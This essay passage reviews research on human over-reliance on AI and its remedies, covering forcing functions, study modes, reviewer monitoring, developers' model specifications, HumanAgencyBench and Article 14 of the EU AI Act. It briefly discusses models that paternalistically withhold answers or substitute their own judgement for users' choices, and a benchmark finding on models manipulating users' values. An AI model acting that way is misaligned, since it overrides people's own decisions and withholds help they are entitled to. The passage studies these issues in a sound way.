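The forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with a wrong suggestion than with none, and their overall score hardly changed. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the figures imply that when it was right, people with forcing functions were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. Making people think therefore seems to help most when an error does much more harm than a good suggestion does good.

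People rated the forcing functions as more complex. They also liked and trusted the AI slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might encourage over-reliance. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the forcing functions. When the AI was wrong, they improved from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Everyone else improved from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

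Buçinca and colleagues did not test people without the AI afterwards, so their experiment is evidence about reliance rather than skill. Most of the evidence that answering first helps people learn comes from education studies, such as the trial across 19 universities.

### Regular practice and study modes

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts regularly do some of their work without AI. In the simple model of fading skill, skill settles at 0.56 when people do a fifth of their work without AI, or one day a week, compared with 0.21 when they do a twentieth. They work more slowly on that day. The model's rates are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones for people who use agents.

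Taking work back can also restore attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), in which people in a flight simulator took over an automated task for ten minutes, then handed it back. Afterwards they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched it. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the improvement probably came from closer attention.

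Beginners need a different kind of help. ChatGPT's Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the whole answer right away, and Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas step by step and checks that the user has understood. According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), nobody had systematically evaluated these modes in live classrooms by October 2025. The best evidence for the approach still comes from similar tools, such as the hint-giving tutor in Turkey, which didn't improve exam results but avoided the harm caused by the plain chatbot.

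Hints alone can leave beginners stuck. In the feedback trial described by Fan, students who received both direct advice and reflective questions revised their work more often than those who received only one. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies in which people learned most when they kept a high degree of control, but only 21% of the studies had enough participants to meet minimum standards. Students can usually switch off a study mode or open an ordinary chatbot in another tab, so the mode mainly helps people who already want to learn.

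### Workplace routines

Employers can make changes that an individual user cannot, such as splitting long reviews among several people in shifts or no longer rewarding staff for the amount of work they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against having someone oversee an AI's work if they benefit when that work is approved. This may be impossible in a small business like the bakery, whose owner benefits from nearly everything she approves.

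Employers could also measure how well people oversee agents. Felder and colleagues cite research in which people reviewing agents' code approved more changes and left fewer comments as they reviewed more of it. The reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or the agents may have improved. Planting known errors in the code would help employers tell which, because an attentive reviewer should still catch them. But employers could also use the data to monitor staff for other purposes, and reviewers might learn to look only for the kinds of error that are planted.

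The table shows how much evidence there is for some of the remedies on the list.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Answer first, or delay the AI's answer | Tested by Buçinca and colleagues on single choices in one short session |
| Ask questions about a plan | Tested by Ghosh and colleagues, with unclear benefit |
| Ask for approval before risky actions | Tested by Anthropic: people refused few dangerous commands |
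| Have software check actions automatically | Tested by Anthropic: it blocked most of the same commands |
| Hand tasks back to people for a while | Tested in a flight simulator; improved attention |
| Do regular work without AI | Recommended from earlier research; long-term effect with agents unknown |
| Plant known errors | Measures attention; unclear whether it improves it |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence as stakes rise | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, untested |
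| Track whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues, untested |

### What developers ask of their models

Developers can also train models to offer some of this help without special tools. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says the Spec now follows five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

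According to the passages of the new Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment" for theirs. It should point out what they may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. For example, it could suggest that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as their decision. Models should also make their actions easy to follow and support people who want to correct them or shut them down.

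Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. A harder case would be a trainee accountant who asks an AI for finished accounts an hour before a deadline. Giving her a hint might strengthen her ability to act for herself, but being faithful to what she wants means giving her the accounts.

Anthropic addresses reliance more directly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The model should act differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in their interest. This guidance helps the trainee only if the model has information showing that she is learning the work.

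Both documents describe how companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) was an early attempt to measure actual behaviour. It tests whether models ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating people's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to people, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. Language models simulated users' requests, helped check that the requests were suitable, and graded the replies.

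The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for human agency, and results varied greatly between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so the overall score alone would hide an important weakness. Newer models have since replaced those tested. The scores also depend on judgements about what counts as good support. A model that gives a short lesson with every answer might score well on encouraging learning but annoy someone who only wanted a train time. Chat replies also reveal little about whether an agent will raise an important choice three hours into a job.

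### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will make some of these remedies compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for signs of trouble and interpret its output correctly. The design must also help them remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

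None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 specifies what people should be able to do, but not how providers should make that possible. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules don't address whether a person can realistically meet the requirements at every decision. A realistic trial with planted errors would test this directly. The high-risk rules would almost certainly not cover the bakery owner's forecast and cake program, or most reports and programs that people commission for everyday work.

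### Friction, convenience and paternalism

Companies have reason to avoid most of these remedies because customers may leave for a product that takes less effort to use. The evidence on this is mixed. People found Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions more complex, but 14 of the 16 developers who tried Waypoint said it made them more confident about large or risky changes, even though they spent more than twice as long on review. The developers were paid volunteers, however, and one said he would normally skip planning for small features.

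This developer's approach makes sense. If the owner values her time at $60 an hour, spending ten more minutes on a plan costs her $10. For a forecast that could lose her $90,000, that time is worth it if it has more than a 1 in 9,000 chance of preventing the loss. For a new menu design, it may never be worth it. If a product requires the same care for both, people will learn to click through, so designers should reserve extra steps for choices that are high-stakes or hard to reverse.

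Some people may have good reasons for wanting only the result. A bakery owner may prefer baking to understanding software, and forcing her to take a programming lesson would not make her freer. But her preference does not determine what she owes other people. A customer with a nut allergy has an interest in somebody checking the kitchen tickets, whether or not the owner enjoys doing it. An accounting firm can require trainees to prepare some accounts by hand because clients will later depend on their judgement.

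Another objection is that better-trained models will soon make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such models do not exist yet, and that even a capable agent has to serve people whose needs conflict. Their reply is stronger for choices that depend on someone's values than for factual errors, which could become too rare to justify checking everything.

A model that withholds help for someone's own good raises a harder problem. Even if students learn more from hints, a particular student may already understand the topic and only be checking her answer, and the model may have no evidence of that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that models should not choose which instructions to follow according to OpenAI's view of what is good. A model can offer a hint and still give the answer if the student asks for it, which respects her choice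 but gives up much of the protection for her learning. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, most people with access to an AI mainly asked it for answers.

People could decide how much help they want from a model before they are tempted to ask for more. A student might ask it to give only hints until she has attempted all ten problems. The model would then be enforcing her rule instead of its own. She would still need to be able to cancel the rule, because her textbook might have a misprint that no hint can help with.
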